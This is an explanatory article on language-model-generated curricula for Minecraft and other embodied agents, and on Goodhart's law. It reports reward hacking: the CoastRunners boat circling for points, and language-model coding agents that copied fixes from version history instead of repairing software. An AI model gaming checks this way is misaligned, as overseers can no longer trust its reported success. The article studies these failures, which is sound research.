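# Language-model-generated automatic curricula for embodied agents, and whether they reduce proxy gaming

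## Goodhart's law, automatic curricula and Minecraft agents

An automatic curriculum chooses an agent's next tasks based on its progress, without a person ordering them. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to generate these curricula, mainly for embodied agents, which act through a body or avatar in a physical or simulated world. The language model receives a description of the agent's situation and history, and proposes a task to try next. It often also writes the program that attempts the task, then checks whether the attempt worked. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes what has become the standard example, a Minecraft agent of the same name that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and keeps generating new tasks for itself.

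Agents trained to maximize one fixed score have often found ways to raise it that their designers didn't want. Constantly changing the tasks might make that harder, since the agent has no single score to maximize. But something still has to decide which tasks are worth trying and which attempts succeed, and an agent could exploit those decisions too.

### Rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. The environment then returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, and the reward is the only information the training process has about what the designers wanted.

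The designers' actual goal often makes a poor reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand stories about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of the dungeon game NetHack. A player wins by carrying an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent so rarely comes close to winning that it learns nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or descend. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

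The score in this story is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that training optimizes in place of what the designers want. Scoring well on it without achieving the goal is proxy gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming. Some goals need a proxy because success is too rare to learn from, and others because nobody can write them down precisely. Dharna and colleagues give an appropriately polite tone of conversation as an example of the second kind.

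### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Machine-learning researchers use Goodhart's law more loosely to mean that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure hard.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The Minecraft examples here are invented for illustration.

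- *Regressional.* The proxy is the goal plus some error, so whoever picks the high scorers also picks large errors. The agent with the most diamonds after an hour is probably a good miner, and it probably also started near a cave.
- *Extremal.* Very high values of the proxy occur in situations unlike the ones where people saw it track the goal. Blocks mined per hour rises with progress in ordinary play, but the agent with the highest count of all may do nothing except dig dirt.
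- *Causal.* Someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Players who own diamond armour tend to be skilled; a console command that gives a beginner the armour leaves him a beginner.
- *Adversarial.* Another party, with aims of its own, works on the measure. Pay an agent for each zombie it kills, in the hope of keeping a village safe, and it may build a device that produces zombies for slaughter.

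The zombie farm is a version of an old story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant also tell this story, but qualify it with the word "supposed".

The regressional case is the mildest and the only one that nobody can avoid, because it needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Write the proxy as

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

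where $G$ is the goal and $\varepsilon$ an error that is zero on average. A candidate can reach a high $M$ through a high $G$, through a high $\varepsilon$, or through some of both, and among the top scorers it is usually some of both. If $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and follow normal distributions, with $\mu$ the average of $G$, the expected value of the goal for a candidate that scored $m$ is

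$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m-\mu).$$

Suppose a designer ranks many mining agents by the diamonds each finds in one hour. Their true averages centre on 4, and skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores. On average, half of an agent's lead over 4 is then luck, so an agent that found 8 diamonds has an expected true average of 6. Choosing it is still the right decision because a higher score still indicates a better miner, but the designer should expect it to find 6 diamonds the next time, not 8.

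The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normal. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Optimizing the proxy harder then makes the outcome worse. A game bug that awards unlimited points is plausibly an error of this kind, and an optimizer that searches long enough will tend to find it.

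*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies how true quality falls as a model optimizes a learned reward, excludes the adversarial variant on the grounds that models at the time were not capable enough to manipulate the measure on purpose.

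### The boat that would not finish

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case of proxy gaming, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players understand that the aim is to finish the race, preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough.

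The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The post attributes this behavior to rewarding "imperfect but easily measured proxies", a practice it describes as often unavoidable.

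DeepMind (2020) treats the target points as a shaping reward, a reward for steps on the way to an outcome, and observes that such rewards can change which policy is best. On that account, the agent learned correctly, but the designers gave it the wrong problem. Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the racetrack. Without the lagoon, or with the targets laid out a little differently, the same reward would probably not have produced endless circles. To judge whether a reward is safe, a designer therefore has to study it together with its environment, which is a large task in an open world such as Minecraft.

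The problem persists in better models. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents across many kinds of task, reports that some models asked to repair software instead looked up the finished repair in the project's version history, or copied the missing function from a duplicate elsewhere on the disk. The developers deleted the histories and duplicates and stopped the agent from changing the test files. Such fixes are the usual remedy, but they work only on loopholes that someone has noticed.

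### Putting tasks in order

Both proxies and curricula can help when rewards are rare. In a curriculum, the agent first practises tasks it can nearly do, then moves on to harder ones.

The order of tasks matters because an untrained agent acts more or less at random and learns only when some of its actions happen to earn a reward. On a hard task, they never do. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) showed this with a five-stage Minecraft maze, which went from a single room with a target to four rooms with lava and walls between them. An agent trained only on the last stage made no progress. An agent that went through the stages in a hand-made order learned the last stage to an acceptable level, and an automatic curriculum worked about as well.

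Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, explain why task order matters using a chain of $N$ tasks, in which an agent that has mastered one task can learn the next but not the one after. If training draws tasks at random, the agent can learn from only one attempt in $N$, so the designers need at least $N$ times as much experience in each round of training to compensate.

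Researchers built automatic curricula long before they used language models to generate them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, made random changes to obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and kept the new courses that were neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers. Direct training failed on some of these courses. On three of them, walkers trained from scratch scored at most 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 points, while a solution needed 230. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, and these had learned to go forward and then stand still in front of the obstacle. Kanitscheider and colleagues asked an agent for one of 107 Minecraft items at a time, and chose mostly items on which its success rate was changing. Their best version learned to obtain 82 items, each in more than 5 percent of attempts, against 17 for an agent that practised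 on items drawn at random. The curriculum does not account for all of that difference, because the better agent also received a bonus for new items.

Both methods choose from a set of tasks that a person defined. POET varies the height of stumps, the width of gaps and a few other terrain features, and the Minecraft curriculum uses a list of 107 items. A language model is appealing here because it can name any task that fits in a sentence. But the hand-defined tasks had a built-in test of success. In POET, the walker's score and its position on the course determined whether it had solved the course, and in Minecraft the agent either obtained the item or failed to. A task written in free prose has no such test, so someone or something has to supply one.

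### Why Minecraft

Minecraft is a building and survival game in which the player breaks and places blocks in a landscape that the game generates for each new world. It suits this research partly because it has no set goal or storyline. Minecraft does not define winning as a race does, so an agent cannot just maximize the game's own score, and choosing what to do next becomes a real problem.

Minecraft's tools also form a natural progression. The player punches trees for logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, and builds a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe. That pickaxe mines stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. A furnace smelts the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. *OmniJARVIS* (2024) notes that a stone pickaxe cannot. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that people who know the game need about 20 minutes,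 or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. An agent that pressed keys at random would take a very long time to get one.

Researchers who train agents on the diamond task usually reward each step toward the diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives one point for each of twelve items, from the first log to the diamond. In the MineRL version of the task, which *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes, the agent earns reward for an item only the first time it obtains it. A variant rewards repeated collection, but only up to the amount the agent needs. Either rule would have kept the boat from scoring indefinitely by hitting the reappearing targets.

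Even so, the ladder is a proxy, and in places a misleading one. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) gives a real example. After crafting a wooden pickaxe, the agent can get the reward for cobblestone fastest by digging straight down and leaving the crafting table behind. But it needs a crafting table to make the next item, the stone pickaxe, so it would have done better to pick up the table first. The best policy for one rung makes the next rung harder to learn, even though there is no bug and every reward is for something the agent needs.

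Perhaps the most important feature of Minecraft for studying proxy gaming is that software can read the game's state. The inventory is a list of counts, and health and hunger are numbers, so a few lines of code can check whether the agent holds an iron pickaxe without relying on a model's judgment. A test that reads success from the game's own state or log is a ground-truth check. It works well for "obtain an iron pickaxe" but much less well for "build a cosy house", because the game doesn't track whether a house is cosy.

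Many language-model agents interact with the game through PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source library for writing Minecraft bots in JavaScript. Its functions find nearby blocks and creatures, manage the inventory, craft, dig, build, fight and send chat messages. The project's documentation lists Voyager among its users, along with mindcraft, another toolkit that connects language models to the game. A program that uses the library can look up the position of the nearest iron ore, while a human player would have to search by eye. For this reason, Wang, Xie and colleagues decline to compare Voyager with agents that see only pixels and move a mouse. They are interested in planning and accumulating skills, and Mineflayer handles most of the perception and movement.

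### The loop

Voyager works in a cycle of four steps. First, GPT-4 proposes a task, following instructions to seek variety and avoid tasks that are still too hard. Second, GPT-4 writes a program to attempt the task, runs it in the game, and revises it using error messages and game feedback. Third, a second instance of GPT-4, called the critic, reads the agent's state and checks whether the program completed the task. Fourth, if the critic reports success, Voyager adds the program to a library of reusable skills. After four rounds of code without success, Voyager drops the task and prompts GPT-4 for another.

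The model's weights stay fixed throughout this cycle, although some later systems, including Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, do train the agent on the tasks and the grades. Goodhart's law can apply even without training, because Manheim and Garrabrant's first two mechanisms require only selection, and Voyager selects constantly. It retries a program until the critic approves, which favours both programs that work and programs that the critic wrongly approves. It also skips tasks that it estimates are too hard, and that estimate may be wrong. The proxy is harder to identify in Voyager than in CoastRunners, where it was the score shown on the scoreboard. It could be the proposer's sense of what is new and feasible, the critic's verdict, or the growing count of stored skills. This leaves open which of these becomes the proxy and how anyone would notice.

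## How the language model chooses the next task

Voyager relies entirely on a long prompt to GPT-4 to judge which tasks are new and feasible. It does not use a formula to rank candidate tasks or training to adjust the choice. Each time the agent finishes or abandons a task, Voyager sends GPT-4 the prompt with updated information about the agent, and GPT-4 replies with some reasoning and one task. The wording of the prompt therefore strongly influences what kind of player Voyager can become.

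### What the proposer receives

The prompt opens with a standing goal, written as if by a player asking for advice. The player wants to "discover as many diverse things as possible", complete as wide a range of tasks as possible, and become the game's best player. Wang and colleagues liken this to novelty search, a family of methods that reward an agent for doing something new rather than for getting closer to a fixed goal.

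The prompt then gives the agent's state as text: its inventory with counts, equipment, position, time of day, health and hunger, biome (the type of landscape), and any chests it has seen. It also names the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks of the agent, so GPT-4 can tell that water or a pig is nearby, but not exactly where.

The prompt then lists the tasks the agent has completed and those it has failed. The second list is headed "Failed tasks that are too hard", but it includes every task Voyager has given up on. The task may have been too hard, but the code may also have had a bug, the area may have had no iron, or the critic may have missed a success. The heading doesn't tell GPT-4 which of these happened. This does limited harm because the proposer can return to a failed task later.

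GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, supplies some background knowledge. It writes five to ten questions about the agent's situation, such as which ores a sparse jungle contains, and attaches a concept to each ("sparse jungle"). Voyager finds a Minecraft wiki page for each concept, and GPT-3.5 uses that page to answer the question. Wang and colleagues consider the wiki optional because GPT-3.5 already has good knowledge of the game.

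GPT-4 doesn't get all of this at the start. A warm-up schedule adds information as the count of completed tasks rises:

| Tasks completed | Information added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Core inventory (logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, furnace, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords, axes), equipment, nearby blocks, position |
| 5 | Nearby creatures |
| 7 | Full inventory |
| 10 | Biome, other blocks seen recently |
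| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, the self-asked questions and answers |

The schedule is meant to start the agent on basic skills and move it gradually to more complex ones. It steers the curriculum without an explicit rule about difficulty, because GPT-4 is unlikely to propose hunting a creature that the prompt doesn't mention.

The last setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Wang and colleagues use zero everywhere except in the proposer, where they use 0.1 to encourage diverse tasks. A temperature of 0.1 still adds very little randomness. If a model would ordinarily pick one word with 60 percent probability and another with 40, this setting cuts the second to about 2 percent. Most of the variety in Voyager's tasks must therefore come from changes in the agent's state and history.

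### The eight criteria

After the standing goal and the description of the inputs, the prompt sets out eight criteria. In paraphrase:

1. Act as a mentor, and choose the task according to the player's current progress.
2. Be specific about which resources to collect, what to craft or which creatures to kill.
3. Give a single short phrase, such as "Mine [quantity] [block]" or "Craft [quantity] [item]".
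4. Don't choose a task that is too hard for the player's present resources and skills.
5. Choose something novel and interesting, such as a rare resource or better equipment, and don't have the player do the same thing over and over.
6. Repeat a task only if harder tasks need more of a resource.
7. Don't suggest building or digging a shelter, even at night.
8. Avoid tasks that nobody can verify from the player's status, which excludes all placing, building, planting and trading.

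Wang and colleagues give a sample inventory that shows how the criteria work together: 4 cobblestone, 7 oak planks, 6 dirt, 4 raw iron, 1 coal, a furnace, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and a stone pickaxe. The choice below was worked out by hand, not taken from Voyager's logs. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so criterion 4 rules it out for now. Crafting the iron pickaxe requires ingots, which the player doesn't have. Collecting more dirt or cobblestone would conflict with criterion 5. But the player has ore, fuel and a furnace, so "Smelt 4 raw iron" is feasible, new and easy to confirm from the inventory. The next task can then be "Craft 1 iron pickaxe", using three of the ingots and two sticks made from the planks.

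The warm-up schedule can change this answer. If the agent had completed only six tasks, the prompt would list the furnace and the coal but leave out the raw iron, which isn't part of the core inventory. GPT-4 would have to infer from the list of completed tasks that the agent had the iron. If it didn't, it might send the agent to mine more ore unnecessarily.

Criteria 4, 5 and 6 conflict, and the prompt doesn't weight them. Interesting tasks are often hard, and preparing for a hard task often means repeating a dull one. GPT-4 balances the criteria afresh for each task, and no score shows how well it did.

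### Only what the critic can check

Under criterion 8, tasks such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a given size are unsuitable because someone would have to look at the screen to confirm them. The version of GPT-4 that Wang and colleagues used accepted only text, so the critic could not check the screen.

The critic gets only a list of the names of nearby blocks, which can show that there is a torch in the area but not how many there are or who put them there. A short program could count the torches, because Mineflayer has a function that returns the block at any position. But someone would have had to write a test for each new kind of task, and Wang and colleagues introduced the critic to avoid that work.

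The designers therefore restricted the curriculum to tasks the verifier could judge, which excluded building, planting and trading. This made the objective narrower than the one they had written at the top of the prompt, since a player who never does these things misses a large part of Minecraft, however many items they collect. The designers made this choice before GPT-4 had proposed any tasks, so it isn't a case of an optimizer exploiting a weak measure. The restriction applies only to the task itself. A program that smelts iron may place a furnace along the way, but GPT-4 may not propose "place a furnace" as a task.

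The restriction makes sense because Voyager stores every program that the critic approves, so a task the critic can't judge may put a faulty program into the library. Excluding those tasks covers less of the game but makes the verdicts more reliable. However, the critic's own prompt still includes an excluded kind of task, planting a wheat seed, as a worked example. It counts as a success if farmland and wheat appear among the nearby blocks, so an agent standing near a villager's field would also pass.

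Criterion 7 rules out building shelters because Wang and colleagues want the agent to explore rather than stay in one place. Distance travelled is one of the measures they use to compare Voyager with other agents. The rule would be poor advice in ordinary play, where a shelter protects a player from the monsters that come out at night and a player who dies drops everything. In these experiments, a dead agent returns to life nearby with its inventory intact, so it has little need of a shelter.

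In a separate demonstration, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a frame of blocks that leads to another region of the game, with human help. People either replaced the critic, by looking at the result and criticizing it, or replaced the proposer, by breaking the project into small steps. This suggests that building was not simply beyond the code-writing model's ability, though much of the success may have come from the helpers' guidance.

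### How much the curriculum contributes

To measure the proposer's contribution, Wang and colleagues replaced it with two simpler curricula and counted how many different items the agent obtained. With the random curriculum, which drew each task from 101 items that Voyager had obtained in the past, the count fell by 93 percent. Voyager normally finds 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, so that drop would leave four or five.

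The hand-made curriculum was a list of ten tasks: mine 3 logs, craft a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine 11 cobblestone, craft a stone pickaxe and a furnace, mine and smelt 3 iron ore, craft an iron pickaxe, and mine a diamond. It also did worse than GPT-4's curriculum.

Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to task order, since some tasks are too hard for an agent that hasn't done the earlier ones. They say of the second that a fixed list takes expertise to write and doesn't account for the agent's situation. For example, an agent that starts in a desert does better to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

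Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison favors the language model more than it appears to. Drawing from 101 items with no regard for ingredients is about the weakest curriculum possible. A few lines of code could restrict the draw to items whose ingredients the agent already has, but the ablation doesn't test this. It is therefore strong evidence that order matters, but much weaker evidence that a language model has to supply the order. The hand-made list is a sensible plan for getting one diamond, but the experiment scored it on the variety of items. Voyager itself reached diamond tools in only one of its three main runs.

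### Impossible tasks

The proposer sometimes sets impossible tasks. Wang and colleagues mention a "copper sword" and a "copper chestplate", neither of which was in the game. The mistake is understandable because the game had copper ingots, and players could make swords from iron, gold and diamond. Voyager wastes up to four rounds of code on an impossible task before adding it to the failed list, unless the critic approves some other item by mistake.

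A fixed list of valid names would have caught the copper sword, but many impossible tasks use only valid names. *MAGELLAN* (2025), which studies agents that choose their own goals, uses a text environment in which 80 percent of the possible goals are impossible. "Grasp rabbit" is impossible when the scene has no rabbit, and "grow desk" is impossible even when there is a desk, because only animals and plants grow. A filter therefore has to check tasks against the scene and the rules as well as the vocabulary.

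Later systems filter proposals in different ways. Yu and Liu's robot system FOSA builds each task from a fixed grammar. Before training, a program checks that the simulator supports the objects, that the robot is suitable and that every number is within an allowed range. These checks remove malformed tasks, but a well-formed task can still be beyond the robot's ability, and FOSA can detect this only by training on the task.

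In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026), a language model chooses battles in the strategy game StarCraft from a list of valid ones. The model named an invalid battle in 5.6 percent of its proposals, about once per curriculum. A second program compares each proposal with the names on the list and substitutes the closest match. The resulting task always exists, but it may not be the one that the model's reasoning supported. Two of the three sample answers in the paper name battles that were not on the list.

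### Interesting and novel

Criterion 5 calls for "novel and interesting" tasks but doesn't define either word. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) addressed the same problem for reinforcement learning agents in *OMNI*. The Minecraft curriculum of Kanitscheider and colleagues favoured tasks with high learning progress, meaning tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. In a large world, such a curriculum can keep choosing learnable but uninteresting tasks forever. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps learning to rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations.

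Researchers have tried to solve this with formulas for novelty or diversity, and Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law to explain why these fall short. An agent rewarded for doing something different can produce endless results that are superficially different but trivial. Voyager's count of distinct items has the same weakness. In one run, wooden, stone, iron and diamond swords, white and black wool, and raw and cooked mutton each counted as one item, the same as the diamond.

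OMNI asks a language model instead. The prompt describes the environment, lists the tasks that the agent already does well, and asks which of the remaining tasks a person would find interesting to learn next. The model's answer then adjusts the learning-progress curriculum. If $L_i$ is the weight that learning progress gives to task $i$, the probability of practising that task is

$$P(i) = \frac{L_i\,m_i}{\sum_j L_j\,m_j},$$

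where $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, among other environments. They treated 15 of its tasks as interesting and added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, from two to ten, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent made no progress on the hard tasks and equal progress on all the others, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would put 86 percent of the practice into boring tasks. With a language model that labelled every task correctly, that share would fall to 0.6 percent. OMNI did better than uniform sampling and learning progress alone.

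A language model's judgment of what is interesting is still a proxy, though probably a better one than a formula. In the Crafter experiment, the researchers decided which tasks were interesting and made the boring ones by changing a number, so the model had to recognize a kind of triviality they had built in. Mislabeling a useful task as boring would be a serious error, because the task would become a thousand times rarer in training.

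Changing only the number in a task can also matter. In Voyager's hand-made curriculum, "Mine 11 cobblestone" provides exactly enough for the next two crafting tasks, a stone pickaxe (3 cobblestone) and a furnace (8). Mining one cobblestone would not be enough for either. To judge whether a variant matters, the proposer has to take into account what the agent will do afterwards.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends OMNI to environments that a language model writes as code, and adds another check for novelty. The task generator can consider only a few earlier tasks at a time, because the archive doesn't fit in its prompt. After it writes a new task, a model compares that task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new. The paper compares this to a researcher checking the literature after having an idea, and argues that evaluating a solution is often easier for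 models than producing one. The extra check should remove obvious duplicates, but if the generator and the judge share a mistaken idea of what is interesting, repeated filtering will reinforce it.

Two 2026 papers choose tasks by a standard closer to "useful later" than "interesting". Both use Craftax, a survival and crafting game for research on open-ended learning. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* instructs a language model to design modified versions of the game that improve the agent's performance in the original. Each task should focus on one bottleneck skill and avoid requiring the agent to go back to earlier floors for basic supplies. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* chooses goals using a model's predictions of whether each of 256 goals is feasible and how much it will help with later ones. One of its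 target tasks is to have at least 64 wood, which OMNI's scheme would probably class as boring. Another is to place a furnace, which Voyager's criterion 8 forbids. Usefulness is easier to test than interestingness, because a researcher can measure whether the agent gets better at the original game or the target task.

### Choosing tasks from video

Voyager's proposer knows about past attempts only from two lists of task names. Pantè and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model would choose better if it could watch the agent play. Their method, Visual Inspection of Policies (VIP), trains a team of StarCraft units on one battle for 10 million steps and records a video of up to 10 seconds. VideoLLaMa2-7B, a small model that accepts video and text, receives the recording along with the win rate and the list of earlier tasks. It then chooses the next battle from 12 maps and 10 difficulty levels.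 After 16 such tasks, the researchers trained the team for another 10 million steps on each of three maps that no curriculum had used, and measured how often it won:

| Curriculum | 10 Marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP, with video | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Same model, text only | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Random tasks | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
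| No curriculum | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Numerical score, best of two | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The clearest result is on the second map, where only VIP learned to win. On the first map, it did no better than the random curriculum. On the third, it did better, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlap, with five runs per method.

Without the video, the language model did worse than random choice on the third map. Random choice is a much stronger baseline here than in Voyager's ablation, probably because every battle on the list is a real task and the team practises each one for a long time. Curricula based on numerical scores, which estimate how much the agent could still learn from a task, did worse than no curriculum. One of them chose the same easy map on 14 of its 19 turns.

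Part of VIP's advantage might come from the units the team practised with. A sample VIP curriculum soon switches from Marines to Stalkers and Zealots for the remaining tasks. These include battles of 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots and against 5, one easier and one harder than the second test map. The choice of units can't be the whole explanation, because the text-only model also chose those two battles in at least one run, and its teams never won the test.

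Pantè and colleagues think the video helps because a team can improve without winning more often. In one case the team lost every match, but the recording showed it gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then losing to the last enemy. VIP kept the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80 percent. This is the best evidence for their explanation, but it is hard to tell whether the model recognized the near-victory or just followed the prompt badly. Its prompt had instructions not to repeat a task and to choose an easier level or another map when the win rate is below about 30 percent, and the model made the right choice by disobeying both.

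The same prompt defines an "interesting" task as one that is within reach but not redundant, and gives moving up one difficulty level on the same map as an example of redundancy. VIP's sample curriculum nevertheless includes such moves. As with the 11 cobblestone, these minor variants may have been worth practising.

### Language models compared with search

A language model's knowledge of difficulty comes mostly from people, but an agent may find different things hard. Pantè and colleagues found that their teams learned more slowly against StarCraft's level 5 opponent than against level 7, although the prompt labels level 5 "Hard" and level 7 "Very Hard". They suggest that the game's developers tuned the levels for human players.

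The problem is more serious for robots. *Generative Flow on Symbolic Abstractions for Embodiment Capability Discovery* (Yu and Liu, 2026) reports that a simulated robot hand never managed to turn a simple cube, even with a loose tolerance, but turned a ball of similar size in more than half of the tasks. Halving a vehicle's wheel torque barely affected how well it kept to a target speed. A language model that judges tasks by how plausible they sound is very unlikely to predict either result.

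Their system, FOSA, learns to propose tasks from the results of training. It assembles a task piece by piece, for example a four-legged robot, a ramp, low friction, a 20-degree slope and a target speed. A language model turns this description into a simulation, and a new policy trains there for 200 million steps. If $J_0$ is the success rate before training and $J$ the rate afterwards, the main part of the task's score simplifies to

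$$F = 4\,(1-J)\,(J-J_0)$$

when training helps, and to zero otherwise. A task that goes from 0 to 50 percent success scores 1, the maximum. One that goes from 0 to 100 percent scores nothing, and neither does one that stays at zero. FOSA adds a bonus for novelty, which it reduces for near-duplicates, and the sampler learns to propose high-scoring tasks more often while keeping some variety.

Yu and Liu compared this with a direct language-model curriculum, which they call LLM-CL. The model receives a description of the robot and simulator, and the last 20 tasks with their success rates, scores and errors. Its instructions are to propose a task that the robot can't do yet but could learn within the budget. Every method had 256 tasks for each of four robots (a vehicle, a hand, a quadruped and a humanoid) and used the same language model, Gemma-4-31B, to build the simulations. The researchers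 then combined what each robot had learned into a single policy and tested it on new tasks, 16 in simulation and 8 on real machines with six trials each:

| Method | How it chooses tasks | Average reward in simulation | Successes on hardware, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSA | Learned sampler | 0.83 | 18 |
| FOSA-LLM | Language model suggests edits within FOSA's grammar | 0.74 | 8 |
| MCTS | Tree search without a language model | 0.63 | 4 |
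| LLM-CL | Language model proposes each task directly | 0.46 | 6 |
| LLM-MCTS | Tree search with language-model suggestions | 0.43 | 4 |

The averages for LLM-CL and LLM-MCTS and all the hardware totals are calculated from Yu and Liu's results for individual tasks. The tree search grows a tree of partly specified tasks and runs more trials on the branches that have scored well.

In simulation, the direct curriculum (LLM-CL) did worse than a search that used no language model to choose tasks. The gap was widest on the humanoid, where LLM-CL averaged about 0.3 and the search about 0.8. But the language model did much better when it suggested small edits within the grammar, so much of LLM-CL's deficit may come from asking the model for a whole task at once. On real robots, LLM-CL did slightly better than the plain tree search, though a difference of two successes in 48 trials means little.

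FOSA's lead over the direct curriculum is large in both settings, but it comes from one round of task discovery per robot and one medium-sized language model. A stronger model might narrow the gap. FOSA's score is also only as reliable as its simulations. If a language model builds a simulation with a faulty success test, an impossible task can look half learned, and the sampler will propose more like it.

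## How skill code is written, tried and stored

Voyager gets at most four rounds of code for each task, and the pseudocode that Wang and colleagues publish breaks a round into four steps:

1. Voyager searches its skill library for the five stored programs most relevant to the task and to the feedback from the last round.
2. GPT-4 receives those programs along with the task, the agent's state, and the previous round's code, errors and criticism. It explains what went wrong, makes a plan and writes a JavaScript function.
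3. The game runs the function and returns the agent's new state, the chat log and any error from the JavaScript interpreter.
4. The critic reads the task and the new state and answers yes or no. After a no, it adds advice for the next round.

After a single approval from the verifier, Voyager stores the program in the skill library and adds the task to the completed list that the proposer reads. After four rejections, it adds the task to the failed list instead. The procedure has no separate test of whether the program is worth reusing, which is a much stronger claim than that the task is done.

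The critic is given the inventory from after the program runs, but not the program itself or the earlier inventory. In the pseudocode, the game resets only at the start of the whole run, so items carry over between rounds. Suppose the task is to mine three logs. The first round's program mines two and crashes, and the second round's program mines one more. The inventory now contains three logs, so the task passes, and Voyager stores only the second program, which mined one log. To try to prevent this kind of problem, the code-writing prompt includes an instruction to write generic functions that check the inventory and collect whatever is missing.

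The prompt also supplies ready-made functions for mining, crafting, smelting, fighting and exploring, so most programs are short sequences of high-level commands. One instruction limits block searches to a distance of 32 and adds "Do not cheat." Another describes how the critic will judge the result: "The task completeness check is also based on your final inventory." This information can help GPT-4 write a program that does the task, but it could equally help it pass the check without doing the task. Wang and colleagues report no case of GPT-4 exploiting it.

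### Repairing the acacia axe

In Minecraft, planks are named after their tree but tools aren't, so three acacia planks and two sticks make a "wooden axe". GPT-4 once wrote a function, `craftAcaciaAxe`, to craft an "acacia_axe". The interpreter stopped at line 18 with an error that no item had that name. In the next round, GPT-4 renamed the function `craftWoodenAxe`, kept the ingredients and changed the item to a wooden axe.

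Other faults show up only in the chat log. A program to craft a stone shovel failed because the agent needed two more planks to make sticks, and the crafting function wrote this to the chat log. GPT-4 then added code to count the sticks and planks and to mine a wood log if necessary.

Both mistakes produced a message that pointed to the cause. A program that runs to the end but does the wrong thing may produce no message, and then only the critic can catch it. If the task in the axe example was to craft an acacia axe, the repaired program made something else, and the critic had to decide whether that counted. Accepting it would be sensible, since the game has no acacia axe.

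### Finding and combining skills

When Voyager stores a program, GPT-3.5 describes the code in up to six sentences. Voyager converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes general advice, and Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are closest to that advice and the latest feedback. The correct program was among the five in 96.5 percent of 309 test retrievals.

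That figure measures whether Voyager finds the right program, not whether the program works. GPT-3.5 writes the description from the code alone, so it will probably describe a program meant to mine ten blocks as mining ten, however many the program actually mines.

New programs can call stored ones by name. Three of the five stored skills that Wang and colleagues print appear to do this: the smelting program calls `craftFurnace`, the fishing program calls `craftFishingRod`, and the plank-making program calls `mineWoodLog`.

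The plank program has a bug that makes it fail when the agent starts without a log. It first checks the inventory for a log and records its type. If it finds none, it mines one but doesn't check the inventory again, so the recorded type stays empty and the program fails when it tries to craft planks of an undefined kind. The program works whenever the agent starts with a log, so the critic may have been right to approve it. However, the critic approved it after one run from one starting point, and Voyager stored it for use from any starting point.

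### How a bad entry spreads

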